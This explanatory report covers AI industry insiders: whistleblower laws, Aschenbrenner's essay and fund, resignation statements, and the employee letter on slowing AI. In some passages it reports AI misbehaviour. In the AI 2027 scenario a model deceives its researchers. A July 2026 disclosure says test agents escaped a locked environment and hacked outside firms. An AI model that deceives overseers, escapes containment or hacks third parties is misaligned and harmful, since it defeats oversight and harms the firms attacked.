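Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, security failures that might let someone steal an advanced model, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger". They could report to a regulator, law enforcement, any member of Congress or a manager.

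Under the bill, a person who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department did not decide within 180 days. She could win her job back, double back pay, damages and legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first. The bill does not mention equity, although a court might include it in damages.

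AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, proposes in *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) that any punishment within 90 days of a report be presumed retaliation unless the employer can show otherwise. It also wants to protect employees whose right to stay in the country depends on their job. New York already treats a threat to report someone to immigration authorities as retaliation.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, showed that it was referred to a Senate committee in May 2025 and had seen no further action by June 2026. That month Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the protections' best chance of getting a vote. Congress was still arguing over the defence bill's contents in December.

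Two other proposals might cover the same people. Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026), in *US Federal*, describe a June 2026 draft of a general AI law that includes whistleblower protections but would override some state AI laws. Whether it would help California's employees depends on which state provisions it overrode. In October, members of both parties introduced a bill to protect whistleblowers at companies that the Federal Trade Commission regulates, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026).

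### An employee who sees a danger but no broken law

Suppose an employee who tests models for dangerous abilities believes a new one could help an amateur make a chemical weapon and kill about 30 people. Her manager read her findings and decided to release the model anyway. The company has followed its published procedures, so she knows of no broken law. The table shows whether each law would protect her if she went to the authorities, and what would change if she expected 300 deaths in one attack.

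| Law | About 30 deaths | About 300 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No, because the harm is below the threshold | Yes |
| New York, section 740 | Yes | Yes |
| EU directive | Only if she reasonably suspects a breach of the AI Act | Same |
| Federal bill, if passed | Yes, if she reasonably believes the company's response was inadequate | Same |

Her position in the EU is stronger than it looks, because the AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks from their most capable models. If she reasonably believed that her company had failed to do this, she could also reasonably believe that it had broken the law. She would have a weaker case if the company had weighed the risk carefully and disagreed with her.

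If she were a product engineer who found the danger by chance, SB 53 might not protect her even if the danger could kill 300 people. If she were a contractor in California, SB 53 would not protect her, while New York's law would generally cover a contractor. This matters because most of the major AI developers are in California, according to MultiState.

None of the American laws would protect her if she took her findings to a newspaper. Even a protected report might achieve little. LawAI observes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act when nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. That could deter many employees, given how much effectiveness mattered in the survey Near and Miceli cited.

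### How far insiders shaped the laws

Insiders influenced the federal bill more clearly than the other bills. Senator Chuck Grassley's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* justifies the bill by citing AI companies' restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements, a practice that former OpenAI employees had exposed a year earlier. The bill's ban on waiving rights by contract addresses those agreements directly. Its provision on stolen models closely resembles Saunders's testimony about security, and Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee that heard Saunders, co-sponsored the bill. The resemblance could be a coincidence, since many people in Washington were already worried about Chinese theft of American AI.

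Insiders had less influence on the wording. Laws protecting government employees have used the phrase "substantial and specific danger" for decades, as Sayidali and colleagues explain. In California, SB 1047 contained whistleblower protections before the open letter appeared. Wiener made them central to his next bill, and the February version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Legislators later added safety rules for companies and removed contractors from the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis. The publicity around OpenAI may have persuaded Wiener that whistleblower protections were the part of SB 1047 most likely to survive, but advocacy groups sponsored the new bill and Anthropic supported it, so employees were one of several influences.

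The signatories got only part of what they asked for. SB 53 created an anonymous channel that reaches directors and protected some reports to the authorities, but it gave employees no general right to criticise their company and no protection for sharing confidential information with the public. The EU directive comes closest to the letter's fourth principle, but it dates from 2019, before any of these people had spoken out.

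### How protection changes the evidence

Legal protection should encourage more employees to report, but it also makes each report less risky for the employee and therefore less convincing. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and one employee is in a position to know. Without protection, the employee would report a real danger 5% of the time and raise a false alarm 0.5% of the time, so a report should increase the official's estimate to 71%. With protection, those rates would be 40% and 8%, so a report should increase the estimate only to 56%.

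The official is still much better off when employees are protected, because he hears about eight times as many of the real dangers. He also learns more when nobody reports, lowering his estimate to 14% instead of 19%. Corroboration is more likely too. If two employees decide independently, the chance that both report a real danger rises from 1 in 400 to about 1 in 6, and two protected reports should raise his estimate to 86%. He may also be able to demand documents.

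These figures assume that protection encourages false alarms more than true ones, which may be wrong. Dyck, Morse and Zingales, whose study of corporate fraud also recorded retaliation, found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care but only 14% elsewhere. Health care employees can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and the economists found no evidence that this led to more frivolous lawsuits. But they also found no increase in whistleblowing after Congress strengthened job protection for corporate employees in 2002. The laws described here offer protection but no rewards, so they may bring few new reports if AI employees respond in the same way.

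These laws mostly protect private reports, so an employee who resigns and forfeits shares to warn the public gives up as much as before. But opponents can now ask why she didn't use the legal channel, and listeners will need to know whether she could have. Someone who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast, for example, has no specific danger to report to California's attorney general.

The public may also hear less from insiders who use the official channels. New York's AI law, which takes effect in January 2027, will let any member of the public report a critical safety incident to a new state office. The New York State Senate's text exempts these reports from freedom of information requests, and the office will publish only anonymised annual totals, starting in 2028.

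## Leopold Aschenbrenner's insider case for winning the AI race, 2024 to 2026

Most of the OpenAI insiders who spoke out in 2024 wanted AI companies to be more careful and to accept outside oversight. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until that April, agreed that the technology was dangerous and that the company was careless. But he concluded that the United States had to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, before China did.

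### Why OpenAI dismissed him

The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over an alleged leak, but it was unclear at the time what they were accused of leaking. In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said that in 2023 he had written a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures needed on the way to AGI, and that he had sent it to three outside researchers for comment. "That's the leak," he said, as NDTV reported. OpenAI considered the document sensitive, but he denied that it was.

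Aschenbrenner thought a memo about OpenAI's weak security had done him more harm. After he shared it with the board, human resources gave him a formal warning, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. By his account, human resources called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive, and OpenAI later told him the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him again. He had also refused to sign the staff letter of November 2023.

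Aschenbrenner and OpenAI agree that he sent a document to outsiders. Seeing the document would help show whether it was sensitive, but not whether OpenAI would have fired someone it trusted for doing the same thing. If his account of the memo is right, he was a whistleblower in Near and Miceli's sense, because he took a specific security problem to people with the power to fix it, but the essay that made him famous was mostly forecast and opinion.

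### The argument of "Situational Awareness"

Aschenbrenner (2024) began *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS*, a 165-page series of essays published in June, with the growth of computing power, which he measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The computing power used to train the largest models had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and better algorithms added about as much again. Together, these make a tenfold gain each year, or 10,000-fold in four years.

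Aschenbrenner wrote that models had gone from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He expected another jump as large by 2027, helped by "unhobbling", his term for turning chatbots into agents that could use a computer and finish long tasks. He therefore considered AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

The argument's weak point is translating computing power into school grades for models. Computing power can be measured, but another 10,000-fold increase may not improve models as much as the last one did. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, the podcaster Patel pressed him on where a model would find the data to learn to work like a colleague. Aschenbrenner replied that models needed to learn to think about a problem for much longer, and that working this out might take six months to three years. OpenAI released o1, its first model of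 that kind, about three months after the interview.

He then argued that AGI would speed up its own development. Companies could run hundreds of millions of copies as AI researchers and fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. At half an order of magnitude a year, a decade's progress is a 100,000-fold gain. The speedup depends on whether research is limited by the number of researchers or by chips. Extra copies can think of more experiments, but they don't supply the computing power to run them, so the acceleration could be much smaller than he expected.

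The rest of the argument was about national security. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would give a decisive military and economic advantage to whoever had it. He wrote that American companies were handing the key secrets to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter". He predicted that the US government would start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because "no startup can handle superintelligence". He called controlling superintelligence an unsolved problem and wrote that failure "could easily be catastrophic", but he thought researchers could solve it and that a comfortable American lead would give them time.

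### What he knew from the inside

Aschenbrenner wrote that everything in the essays came from public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field or "SF-gossip". His time at OpenAI therefore matters much more for some steps in his argument than for others.

| Step | Main support | Could an outsider check it in 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power and algorithms | Published trends and press reports | Yes |
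| AGI by 2027 | Those trends, plus his judgement of what they would produce | Only in part |
| AI speeding up AI research | Reasoning about future systems | No, and neither could an insider |
| Weak security | Partly what he had seen at OpenAI | No |
| China and the government project | Political judgement | Insiders had no special access |

He told Patel, for example, that GPT-4's training cluster had reportedly used about 25,000 chips and 10 megawatts of power. Anyone who had read the press reports could have multiplied that power by ten every two years, as he did, to project a one-gigawatt cluster in 2026 and a 100-gigawatt cluster in 2030, which would use more than a fifth of American electricity production.

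Readers most needed an insider for Aschenbrenner's claim about security. William Saunders supported it in his Senate testimony in September 2024. Saunders wanted more oversight of AI companies, not a race with China, so he had no reason to help Aschenbrenner's case. But Aschenbrenner's criticism of "the nation's leading AI labs" also covered Anthropic and Google, and both men had worked at OpenAI, so their agreement is poor evidence about security at the other two companies.

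### Who acted on the essay

The essay went viral, as Fortune (2025) recounted, and Ivanka Trump shared it. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) drew ten lessons from it and warned that it relied heavily on speculation, but called it a useful synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley. The computer scientist Aaronson, in a blog post also titled *Situational Awareness*, called it "one of the most extraordinary documents I've ever read". Aaronson was a friend of Aschenbrenner's and had worked on the same team, so his praise is little evidence of whether the essay changed strangers' minds.

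In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations. The top one was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, MeriTalk reported. This closely resembles the project Aschenbrenner had described five months earlier, and some commissioners may well have read his essay. But the commission could have reached the idea without him, since its job is to study competition with China and the Manhattan Project is the obvious comparison for any American who wants a crash programme. Better evidence of his influence would be a draft that changed after the essay appeared, or a commissioner who credited it.

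The recommendation did not lead to such a programme either. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared the essay with events up to May 2026 and found that most of its technical forecasts had come true or were on course, while most of its political proposals had made no progress. Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, the leading companies had not merged their efforts, and the government had loosened export controls. Some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines have yet to pass.

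Investors staked money on Aschenbrenner's forecast. On the day the essay came out, he was already starting an investment firm with money from Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. They presumably knew his views before the public did, so their backing doesn't show that the essay itself persuaded anyone.

### The hedge fund

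Aschenbrenner named his fund Situational Awareness and invested heavily in companies supplying the AI boom he had predicted. According to Fortune (2026), by March 2026 its largest disclosed holding was Bloom Energy, a maker of fuel cells, and it had also bought into companies that controlled large amounts of computing power.

NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI* reported that the fund had $45 billion in assets at the start of July 2026. The fund had borrowed heavily, and when AI shares fell, its banks demanded more collateral. It had to sell most of its publicly traded shares to Citadel, a larger hedge fund, at a discount. On 19 November, Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* put the fund's size at more than $10 billion, mostly in private companies, including an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic.

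Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund had lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year, according to Dina (2026) in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. These figures are consistent with the fund's 439% gain in the first half, as reported by The Decoder. That gain would have turned $100 into $539, and a 65% loss would then have left $189. Someone who invested $100 at the end of June would have had $35 left.

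Aschenbrenner has a clear conflict of interest. If people believe him, companies and governments spend more on electricity and chips, and his holdings rise whether or not he is right about superintelligence. A pause in AI development would probably cost him a great deal. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Prajan, 2026) notes that his wife, Avital Balwit, is chief of staff to Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

His defenders can answer that he acts on his own advice, like the solar ambassadors who put panels on their own roofs. Fortune (2025) described the fund as the financial expression of faith in AGI. Someone who privately expected AI to stall would hardly have borrowed so much to bet on it. But hedge fund managers usually take a share of the gains without having to repay their clients' losses, so the size of the fund exaggerates what he personally had at risk. The amount of his own money he kept in it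 would be a better test of his conviction.

Aschenbrenner's investment fund is good evidence that he expects rapid AI progress, but almost no evidence of whether he sincerely believes that racing China is wise, because an investor who thought the race was madness could own the same shares. Daniel Kokotajlo's readiness to give up his OpenAI equity was stronger evidence of what he thought of the company.

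### Kokotajlo's "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in the same month as Aschenbrenner, and the two expected AI to progress at about the same speed. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. OpenBrain's models take over programming early in 2027 and then AI research, and they reach superintelligence around the end of the year. China steals one of the models, and the US government develops closer ties with the company. Nearly all of this is consistent with Aschenbrenner's essay.

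The scenario departs from the essay when OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model is deceiving them. In one ending, the company presses on because China is only months behind, and AI systems that never shared human goals eventually wipe out humanity. In the other, it stops using the model and builds safer ones whose reasoning people can read. Humans stay in control, although a small committee ends up with enormous power. Aschenbrenner hoped a lead over China would allow time for safety work. Kokotajlo and his co-authors showed how fear of losing the lead could stop anyone from using that time. Jacob Coxon later described a version of the race argument at Anthropic.

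### How the dates have held up

Kokotajlo's median estimate had already moved to 2028 when *AI 2027* came out. In November 2025 he said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave a date of around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. Evidence from 2026 has since pointed to events closer to the original scenario.

In *AI 2027*, help from AI makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027. The evaluator METR, working from Anthropic's internal data, estimated that by October 2026 the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research, according to *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), a Chinese report on Aschenbrenner's letter to investors. METR's estimate falls between the scenario's two figures, though it covers only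 one company and uses a different measure.

Aschenbrenner has moved his dates very little. In that letter, dated 24 November 2026, he forecast that Claude would automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November, with full superintelligence in 2028. 凤凰网's *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026) points out that he admitted to assuming the curve behind the Claude forecast rather than fitting it to data. He was also writing to clients who had just lost most of a large gain and might withdraw their money.

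Aschenbrenner's record since 2024 is still impressive. Prajan quotes the *New Yorker* writer Stephen Witt, who credits him with predicting that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the American defence budget, that Chinese spies would target AI companies, and that AI would outperform people with doctorates at intellectual tasks. By contrast, a critique in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, relied on a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would automate work such as AI research by 2060, a date that now looks much too late. According to figures in Aschenbrenner's letter, AI agents at OpenAI already put in about eight working days for each human one, up from 0.7 in May 2025.

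However, the most dramatic step in his essay, a decade of algorithmic progress in one year, has not happened. It would require at least a tenfold acceleration, and he put the current figure at two to three times. Lawfare's dates were wrong, but its other objection still holds. An error of even a decade in a forecast can change which policy makes sense, because a crash programme is harder to justify if there is time to negotiate.

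### When insiders agree on the facts and differ on policy

Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo agree that AI is advancing very fast, that companies guard their models badly and that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence. Their agreement is stronger evidence because they favor different responses, but it is weaker than agreement between strangers because they worked at the same company, knew many of the same people and extrapolated from the same trends.

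Neither man could learn from his job at OpenAI which policy was right. Suppose, for example, that two former colleagues think losing control of AI and letting China build superintelligence first would be equally disastrous. They also agree that China has a 5% chance of getting there first if America races and a 30% chance if it slows down. They disagree only about the risk of losing control.

| | Chance of losing control | Chance that China is first | Total chance of disaster |
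|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist, if America races | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| Optimist, if America slows down | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| Pessimist, if America races | 60% | 5% | 65% |
| Pessimist, if America slows down | 20% | 30% | 50% |

The optimist should want to race and the pessimist should want to slow down. Testing models may help them estimate the risk of losing control, though they evidently interpret that experience differently. It gives them no particular insight into China. If an agreement that both governments could verify cut China's chance of being first from 30% to 10%, the optimist's risk from slowing down would fall to 20%, and he should favor slowing down too. The people best placed to judge whether such an agreement is possible are those who know about arms control and Chinese politics, most of whom have never worked at an AI company.

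## Vague and specific resignation statements, late 2024 to early 2026

Aschenbrenner put dates on his forecasts, so critics could compare them with what happened. Most people who left AI companies wrote far less, and some made almost no claims that readers could check.

### Miles Brundage and Steven Adler

Brundage resigned from OpenAI in October 2024. He had worked there for more than six years, most recently advising its executives and board on preparing for AGI. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" and that the world was not ready either. He said OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this, and that being unready now was different from being off track. He had told the executives and board where he saw gaps, but he did not list them publicly.

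His clearest complaint was that OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had become too much, although he thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write them. Fortune (2024) linked this to Altman's earlier anger at Helen Toner over her paper.

Brundage also made requests whose outcome anyone could check. He wanted Congress to properly fund the US AI Safety Institute and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which oversees exports of AI chips. In 2025 the government renamed the institute, dropping the word "safety". Brundage later founded a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

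His tone was friendly. He thanked Altman for comments on a draft and encouraged most people who could work at OpenAI to do so. Obsolete's *End of an Era* nevertheless treated his departure as a sign that the old OpenAI no longer existed.

Adler, who had led safety work on OpenAI's product launches, announced his departure in January 2025. According to BGR's *ChatGPT Safety Researcher Quits, Says He's 'Pretty Terrified'*, he had left in mid-November 2024, and the news came out on the day the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek sent technology shares down. Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, quotes him as calling the race to AGI "a very risky gamble" and saying that no company knew how to keep such systems working towards human goals. Adler asked the companies to be candid about the regulation they needed.

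Adler did not accuse OpenAI of any particular decision. He did not immediately answer a request for details that Nolan sent outside working hours. Her article also quoted Stuart Russell, who compared the race to running towards a cliff edge. Russell had reached much the same view from outside, so readers mainly learned from Adler's posts that someone who had worked on the problem at OpenAI was frightened too. Adler was more specific in October 2025, when he wrote in the *New York Times* that OpenAI should publish evidence that it had reduced the mental health risks of ChatGPT before it allowed erotic content.

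### Mrinank Sharma's letter

Sharma led safeguards research at Anthropic until 9 February 2026. He told his colleagues in *Why I Left Anthropic* that the world was "in peril" from AI, bioweapons and a series of connected crises. He came closest to an accusation when he wrote that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He named no model, incident or decision, and said he had seen the same difficulty in himself and in society. He made no requests of his colleagues or the company, and said he hoped to study poetry.

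Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened* called the letter "extreme vagueposting", PC Gamer titled its article *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost*, and Landymore complained in Futurism that the letter was "painfully devoid of specifics". Gizmodo and PC Gamer also mocked a footnote recommending a book on "CosmoErotic Humanism".

In another footnote, which deserved more attention, Sharma wrote that he had described the pressures at greater length in two internal documents. He named both but said confidentiality agreements stopped him from sharing them. One was about strengthening Anthropic's safety mission through internal transparency and accountability. A journalist could have asked the company for that document by its title.

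Sharma had written to people who probably had access to those documents, and he had not expected the letter to spread so widely. He then began a planned period of silence. Because he had made no specific accusation, Anthropic had little to respond to.

### Zoë Hitzig's prediction about advertising

Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same week, as it began testing ads in ChatGPT. She had spent two years there, working partly on how the company priced its models. In a *New York Times* essay that DT Next reprinted, she wrote that the first ads would probably follow OpenAI's published principles but that later ones might not, because advertising would give the company strong reasons to override its rules. She pointed to Facebook, which had once promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes.

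She proposed a surcharge on business customers to subsidise free access, an independent board with binding power over the use of conversations for advertising, or a trust to control users' data on their behalf. Gizmodo doubted that the public would care, citing a survey in which 83% of people said they would keep using the free version despite the ads.

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) set out the original rules on 9 February, and readers can test Hitzig's prediction against them. OpenAI promised to label ads, keep them separate from answers and never let them influence what ChatGPT wrote. It also said that during the test it would not show ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics".

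In April OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default near medical, legal and financial advice, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026). In July the analytics firm SE Ranking found ads on about 29% of the commercial healthcare prompts it tried. The figure does not show that OpenAI broke its rules, because it covers shopping queries, not personal conversations about health, and SE Ranking sells a tool for tracking such ads.

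Other rules became stricter. Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals* found that OpenAI had banned ads in conversations about personal health. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) described ads chosen only from the current conversation, whereas in February OpenAI had planned to use past chats too.

Hitzig was therefore partly right. OpenAI loosened one of its published limits within about two months, although it had said from the start that it would expand as its safeguards matured. None of these changes shows that ads have influenced ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI's promise that they won't is probably the one users care about most. The incentive she described has grown. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system.

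Her essay was the easiest of the four statements to check, but it depended least on inside knowledge. An outside economist could have read the same rules and made the same comparison with Facebook. Her only claim that required an insider, that OpenAI seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer, is about as vague as Sharma's.

### Departures from xAI and Google DeepMind

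AI Central called that week's departures an "exodus". They included Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of Elon Musk's company xAI, who left on good terms and predicted that AI would probably be improving itself in a loop within twelve months. He offered no evidence and was not really giving a warning. But people will be able to judge his forecast in February 2027 if they can agree on what counts as a loop.

Several Google DeepMind employees reportedly resigned in early 2025 over military work, after Google dropped a promise not to develop AI for weapons. Anyone could confirm that change by comparing the old and new versions of Google's published principles. Whether dropping the promise was wrong is a question of values, on which DeepMind's staff have no special authority.

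### Why insiders stay vague

Confidentiality agreements affect which memories people share as well as how much they reveal. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls his junior job at the company in 2022 and 2023. He favoured emotionally intense moments in the account, partly because he remembered them better and partly because describing them did not violate the spirit of the agreements he had signed. The public may therefore learn how it felt to work at a company but not what the company did, which can make former staff seem more emotional than they are.

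These agreements protect some legitimate secrets, such as a training method that a competitor would pay a lot for, but they can also cover ordinary facts about how a company makes decisions. A researcher without a lawyer can't easily tell what a court would allow them to disclose, so a cautious one will say less than the law allows.

Publishing other details could help someone do harm. Sharma had worked on defences against bioterrorism. If someone in that job knew that a safeguard failed on certain questions, publishing an example would show attackers how to get past it.

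Insiders also want to protect their former colleagues. Vendrov changed pronouns and other details that might identify people. In a small team, people can tell which manager a complaint is about even if it names nobody. Insiders may also have practical reasons to stay on good terms with the company. OpenAI had offered money and early access to models to Brundage's new project, though he had not decided whether to accept.

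Finally, many insiders don't know enough to be specific. Vendrov wrote that he had very little idea what was happening at Anthropic overall, because it had so many silos and secrets. Brundage thought that whether OpenAI would be ready in time depended on regulation, its safety culture and how hard the technical problems turned out to be, so a precise answer would have overstated what he knew.

Readers usually can't tell which of these reasons lies behind a vague statement.

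### How audiences fill the gap

After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman without a proper explanation, people online began asking "What did Ilya see?", referring to Ilya Sutskever. Many assumed he had seen a frightening new AI system, and the report about Q* seemed to confirm it. Sutskever did not publicly settle the matter, and the question became a running joke.

Two years later, The Information ran a column headlined "What Ilya Saw: Mira Murati's Screenshots About Sam Altman". The documents that emerged were about Altman's conduct, though Sutskever may also have been worried about the technology.

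Readers did something similar with Sharma's letter. NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* summarised it as a resignation over conflicts with the company's values, and noted that it followed the release of Claude Opus 4.6, a model he had not mentioned. Hawley's *A 'World in Peril'* (2026) linked it to doubts about the stability of Anthropic's leadership. South First's *A coincidence that felt consequential* (2026) reported that people also merged the letter with a separate Anthropic report on sabotage, although Sharma had expressed regret and accused nobody.

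Readers can interpret a vague resignation statement to fit what they already believe, so a person who fears AI imagines a hidden disaster and a sceptic concludes that there was nothing to disclose.

### Whether detail makes a claim more believable

In *Trivial Persuasion in the Courtroom* (1989), Bell and Loftus asked people to read summaries of a robbery and murder trial. Witnesses who remembered trivial details, such as exactly what a customer had bought, influenced verdicts more, even when the details had nothing to do with the culprit. Participants seemed to treat the details as a sign of good memory, which can be a mistake. In Wells and Leippe's 1981 study of a staged theft, witnesses who identified the thief correctly tended to remember their surroundings less well.

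Detail can also make a forecast seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher figure, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The same error may make a vivid story about how AI will escape human control seem more likely than it is.

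Whether anyone can check the details therefore matters more than how many there are. Nahari, Vrij and Fisher reported in 2014 that liars gave fewer checkable details than people telling the truth, presumably because they feared exposure. But an honest AI researcher may leave out such details because of a contract, so their absence is weaker evidence of lying than it would be for an ordinary witness. These studies also mostly concern people describing past events, whereas much of what AI insiders say is opinion or forecast.

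### One complaint at three levels of detail

Suppose a departing researcher wants to write, "Commercial pressure kept making us put safety second." She could make the complaint more specific without revealing a test result, a training method or a colleague's name.

| Invented statement | What an outsider could test |
|---|---|
| "Last year managers twice shortened safety testing so that a model could launch on time." | Whether published test reports became thinner, and whether the company denies it |
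| "The company promised to finish its bioweapons tests before every launch. Last autumn it launched a model before finishing them." | What the published policy promises, what the model's safety report states about the tests, and when they ended |
| "Two colleagues and I objected to that launch in writing. The company can prove me wrong by publishing the date the tests ended." | Whether the colleagues confirm it, whether a regulator can obtain the objections, and whether the company will give the date |

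The first version could have an innocent explanation, since shorter tests may be better. That explanation would not rebut the second version, which compares the company's conduct with its own promise. In California, the conduct described in the second version might also violate SB 53, if the company had told the public that it was following its policy.

The third version adds no accusation, but it shows readers where the evidence is and what would refute her. It is also riskier to invent, because checking a single date could expose the lie. An honest writer faces risks too. Her managers may guess who the colleagues were, and a broad confidentiality agreement could forbid all three versions, so she would need legal advice before publishing any of them.

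If she knows of no shortened test or broken promise, she can't honestly write any of these. She could still write, "I know of no broken rule, but I think the tests are too weak to detect a dangerous model." Readers would then know this was her judgement, and other experts could examine the published tests and disagree.

### When many people give vague warnings

Insiders might reasonably reply that vague warnings still count when enough people give them. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a company is reckless, and that a vague warning is 1.5 times as likely from a reckless company's staff as from a careful one's. One warning should raise the observer's estimate only to 27%, but four independent warnings should raise it to 56%. One specific claim, confirmed by investigators and 20 times as likely if the company was reckless, would raise it from 20% to 83%.

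Vague warnings are hard to combine. Brundage and Adler were mainly describing the whole industry, Sharma was writing about the world as well as Anthropic, and Hitzig was worried about advertising at OpenAI. Together, the four statements are reasonable evidence that people close to the work are uneasy, but they are not four warnings that one company is reckless.

Repeating a warning does not guarantee a larger audience either. Leike's complaint about OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, according to Fortune (2026), while Sharma's letter reached about 1 million in its first 48 hours. Jacob Coxon's warning spread much further that September, although Fortune noted that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023. Fortune attributed the difference to his reach and a more receptive political climate, not obviously to a better argument.

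## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 and its effects

On 21 July 2026, seven weeks before Jacob Coxon resigned, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a locked environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside firms (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). One was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which had contained the break-in days before OpenAI linked the break-in to its tests. Anthropic made a similar announcement about its models within about a week, and both companies paused some evaluations, according to Huamani.

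### The July letter from employees

On 28 July employees of the frontier companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies thought they could be close to automating AI research, after which AI might improve faster than people could understand or control it. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, because each generation of AI helps to build the next. The employees argued that competition stopped any company or country from slowing down alone, and that there was no way to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

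The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a slowdown later, not a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Nolan found the wording careful and slightly vague, but some signatories were blunter in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an "intelligence explosion", in which AI keeps creating better AI, to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race".

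By early August the letter had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026). The signers included Dario Amodei, several other Anthropic co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, also signed after moving to new companies. The total is hard to interpret without knowing how many people had the chance to sign and declined.

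In 2024 all four current OpenAI employees who signed the right-to-warn letter withheld their names. Two years later the company's chief scientist openly signed a statement, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. An ordinary employee who signed was agreeing with her bosses, so her signature is weak evidence of how strongly she felt. The executives' signatures are more informative, because they were admitting that they might lose control of their product while Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. But a slowdown that bound every competitor would hurt their companies far less than slowing down alone, so signing was not entirely against their interests.

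Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that people should pay attention to such agreement among bitter rivals. Axios pointed to the obstacles to a slowdown. About 40% of the US stock market was tied to hopes for AI, and American companies and policymakers feared that slowing down alone would let China take the lead.

### What Coxon posted

Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced his resignation in seven posts on X on the evening of 8 September, California time. In the first, he wrote that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, that neither was acting responsibly, and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

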